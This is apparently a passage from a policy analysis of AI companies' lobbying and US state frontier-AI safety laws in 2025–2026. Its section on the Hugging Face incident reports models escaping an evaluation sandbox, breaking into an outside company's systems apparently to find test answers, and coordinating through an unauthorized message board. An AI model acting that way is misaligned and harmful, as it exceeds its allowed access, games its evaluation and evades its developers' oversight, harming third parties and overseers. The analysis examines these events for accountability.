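Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, contradicted this account in May when he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI denied donating to Build American AI. Public filings cannot settle the matter because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman, and his remark is weak evidence against two explicit denials.

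There is better evidence that OpenAI's policy staff helped start the network. Lehane advised on its creation, and OpenAI confirmed that he was consulted but said he had no current role. The network was therefore not wholly separate from the company, though Brockman's donations do not establish what OpenAI's policy was. Seven OpenAI employees took the other side, giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules.

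Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs that back candidates (Axios, 2026). The restriction keeps Anthropic's $40 million out of campaigns, but the donations may free other donors' money for them. The group had plenty of other money to use, having raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

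The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It names OpenAI among the donors, but its total does not separate company donations from individual ones, so the total does not refute OpenAI's account.

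### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that Anthropic supports regulation because it would burden competitors. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made this argument in June 2025, in response to Amodei's essay on the moratorium. Sacks later criticized Anthropic's proposals, comparing them to a department of motor vehicles for AI. Amodei replied that he favored "rules of the road" with room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Fortune (2026).

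Amodei had answered the charge in more detail in October 2025. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Smaller frontier developers still have some lighter duties under the law. Startups are also among Anthropic's most important customers, so he saw no sense in harming them. When Anthropic first funded Public First Action, it said that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

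This answer is fairly good for startups but does not cover large rivals. Anthropic said it already did most of what SB 53 required, so the law would be less of a burden on it than on a competitor that disclosed little. Its advantage over OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft was probably small, since Anthropic said they had adopted similar practices.

The charge applies more strongly to Anthropic's 2026 framework, which would add independent evaluations and could let the government block releases. Its computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, but a well-funded newcomer could meet the spending test before it had much revenue. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar problem. Khan wrote that its audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for startups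 reaching the frontier, and that whether they entrenched the leading companies would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid.

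## OpenAI's support for state laws in 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI backed two Illinois bills, one that would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes and one that required them to hire independent auditors.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable if its frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. This protection would cover harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from acts by an unsupervised model that would be crimes if a human committed them. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency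 report. It would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly, but not recklessly, and the model then helps someone make a chemical weapon that injures 200 people. If the developer had met the publication conditions, the victims could not recover damages from it for negligence.

A developer that had written a similar protocol would also count as meeting those conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. This was close to what Lehane had asked Newsom for in August 2025. The federal option was a little stricter than the one Lehane had proposed, because the agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models and let it release information about its evaluations. But developers would gain more, because they would be protected from victims'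 lawsuits, while Lehane had asked only for relief from California's requirements.

OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Two legal scholars criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable even if they did not act intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Shielding developers from liability can be reasonable if they adopt better safety practices in exchange, but SB 53 already required OpenAI to publish similar documents, so Illinois would have gained little from OpenAI.

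Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which legislators later carried forward as SB 315.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said the company had backed the bill because it would help harmonize state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

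This explanation is hard to accept. SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything. The protocol and the transparency report were conditions for the shield, so without the shield the bill contained almost nothing to support. Its sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

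### The audits in SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law as closely tracking SB 53's definitions, thresholds and structure. The two laws define incidents the same way, but SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days.

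The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028, two years before the audits that California legislators removed from SB 53 would have begun. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

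Auditors do not judge whether a framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak one could still pass an audit. That may help explain why both companies were comfortable with the bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred from their endorsements that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

SB 315 also allows deemed compliance, which can cover the whole act, while SB 53's covers only incident reporting. But Illinois may accept only federal rules that include equivalent incident reporting and audits, and a developer that breaks those rules violates Illinois law. Signing the EU Code or an agreement with CAISI does not qualify.

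The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI's support set it apart from industry opponents of the bill, including the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53, was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed mandatory audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

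### The Midas Project's allegation

An audit could help settle disputes like the one over SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) at that risk level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them, according to *They asked for regulation* on the blog Control Plane Labs. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

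OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). It said the framework called for those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that it did not believe this model had that ability.

The allegation remains unproven, and the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case. Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 depends on how its own framework is interpreted. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but not a failure to follow a framework, so even an honest misreading could be a violation. An auditor in Illinois could read the internal test results, whereas a watchdog in California has to work from what the company publishes.

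### New York and reverse federalism

New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement too. Negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for that change. OpenAI backed the version that became law, and in April 2026 a spokesperson cited the company's work with New York lawmakers as evidence that it supported transparency. Anthropic reportedly also welcomed the law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

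By May, Politico was describing OpenAI's work in the states as a backup strategy for a deadlocked Congress. Lehane calls it "reverse federalism": states pass laws that mirror one another, the laws add up to a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. In his post of July 15, Lehane named three elements that state laws should share:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that developers publish along with their results;
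- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

Lehane credited California with the basic disclosure framework, New York with showing that another state could adopt it, and Illinois with adding verification. He thought legislators often add provisions to win votes, and warned that without discipline this "policy creep" would produce a patchwork that wasted developers' resources. His list of state contributions leaves out whistleblower protections, which are in SB 53 and which he wanted in federal law. He did not say whether he considered them policy creep when a state adopts them.

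He also warned about "mission creep". He argued, much as he had in 2025, that states should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. He did not extend this to outside audits, which he praised Illinois for requiring.

The deemed compliance that OpenAI requested in August 2025 would have left it with no duties to California. Reverse federalism, by contrast, requires it to publish a framework and report incidents for each state, and to undergo an audit where the state requires one. Lehane still wanted to avoid conflicting rules, but he now proposed making the states' duties similar instead of exempting developers from them.

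Calvin disliked the name. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He has a point, since Congress has often built on state laws. Lehane's version is distinctive because it limits how far states should go in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face incident

The laws' shared definitions of an incident proved weak within days. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

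Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic, too, said that month that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and infiltrated three outside organizations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

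SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. The table applies the law's four definitions, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | The July attack |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but the known harm was far below 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage |
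| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, but state officials did not treat the attack as reportable |

The deception category is the hardest to rule out. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion would not automatically cover models that deceived OpenAI during it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

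The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the agents coordinated through a message board OpenAI had not authorized, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. But bypassing a control is not necessarily deception, and any deception would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe to be reportable. The state's emergency services official said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concluded that it probably fell below the thresholds in New York and Illinois too.

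Even if SB 53 had required a report, it would have gone to Cal OES and been exempt from the public records law. The incident reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face who had attacked it.

### The proposed amendments to SB 53

In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

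OpenAI also proposed a duty to notify victims. A developer would have to give prompt written notice if one of its models, during development or evaluation, got past another organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

These proposals address problems exposed by the July attack. Better monitoring might have caught the attack earlier, since OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing days after Hugging Face had shut it down. With a notice, Hugging Face would have known where the attack came from. But as OpenAI described them, the proposals would not change the four incident definitions, so a similar attack could still go unreported to the state. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but said OpenAI was still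 working out which ones the rules should cover.

Calvin welcomed the request for rules on models in training. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped.

The request came in the last days of the California legislature's session, and Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks on August 3. The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 before it adjourned, and no amendment to it was among the California bills that Lehane listed on September 9 as on their way to Newsom. In September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called instead for an independently verified agreement among AI companies to pace the development of more powerful models.

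### Would stricter rules protect OpenAI from competition?

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the amendments could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews, all of which slow development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which supports the point about cost. It had made the same argument on behalf of small firms in its 2025 letter to Newsom.

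Lehane replied in his September post that frontier safety rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. He also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely write their own safety rules.

This answer works for most startups, but less well for one that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue. In its August 21 post, OpenAI asked for monitoring of "frontier models" but did not say whether the requirement should apply to every frontier developer or only to those above the $500 million threshold. Limiting it to large developers would address much of Kimura's objection, but dangerous models at smaller companies would not get the same monitoring.

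OpenAI might also gain an advantage over large rivals. By September it had expanded its monitoring and introduced universal monitoring for its new model, Astra, so the amendments would have required competitors to pay for precautions that OpenAI had already taken. As with the similar charge against Anthropic, this advantage does not make the rule bad. Kimura himself thought the requirements could benefit OpenAI and still be necessary.

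### The September endorsements

In the same September post, Lehane endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls, audits and other protections for young people who use companion chatbots.
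- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes, or the benchtop equipment for making them, to follow federal screening standards.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only Newsom's decision. The company had written to him on August 28 in favor of SB 1119 (*Senate Bill 1119*, 2026). It is unclear whether Newsom signed the bills or whether Anthropic took a position on them.

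Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's position changed most clearly on SB 813. It still preferred federal rules for independent technical assessments, but Lehane now wanted California to help build the system until Congress acted. He also wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which left states more room than his July warning about policy creep had suggested.

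Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, along with independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. This is accurate for SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed before the House vote, but misleading for SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis did not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters, and according to The Next Web, the company did not support it until after Newsom had signed it. Calvin called the company's claim "a little funny".

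An OpenAI spokesperson had gone further in April, saying the company had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties. OpenAI may have influenced the text of SB 53, but there is no good evidence that the company helped pass the bill.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who had criticized the 2025 letter, criticized the industry more broadly: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's known proposals were narrower, concerning rules on frontier models. Lehane's answer, that more capable models had changed the company's view, is plausible for the September bills. It does not explain why OpenAI supported a liability shield as late as April, or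 why it later described itself as a supporter of SB 53 without mentioning the exemption it had sought.
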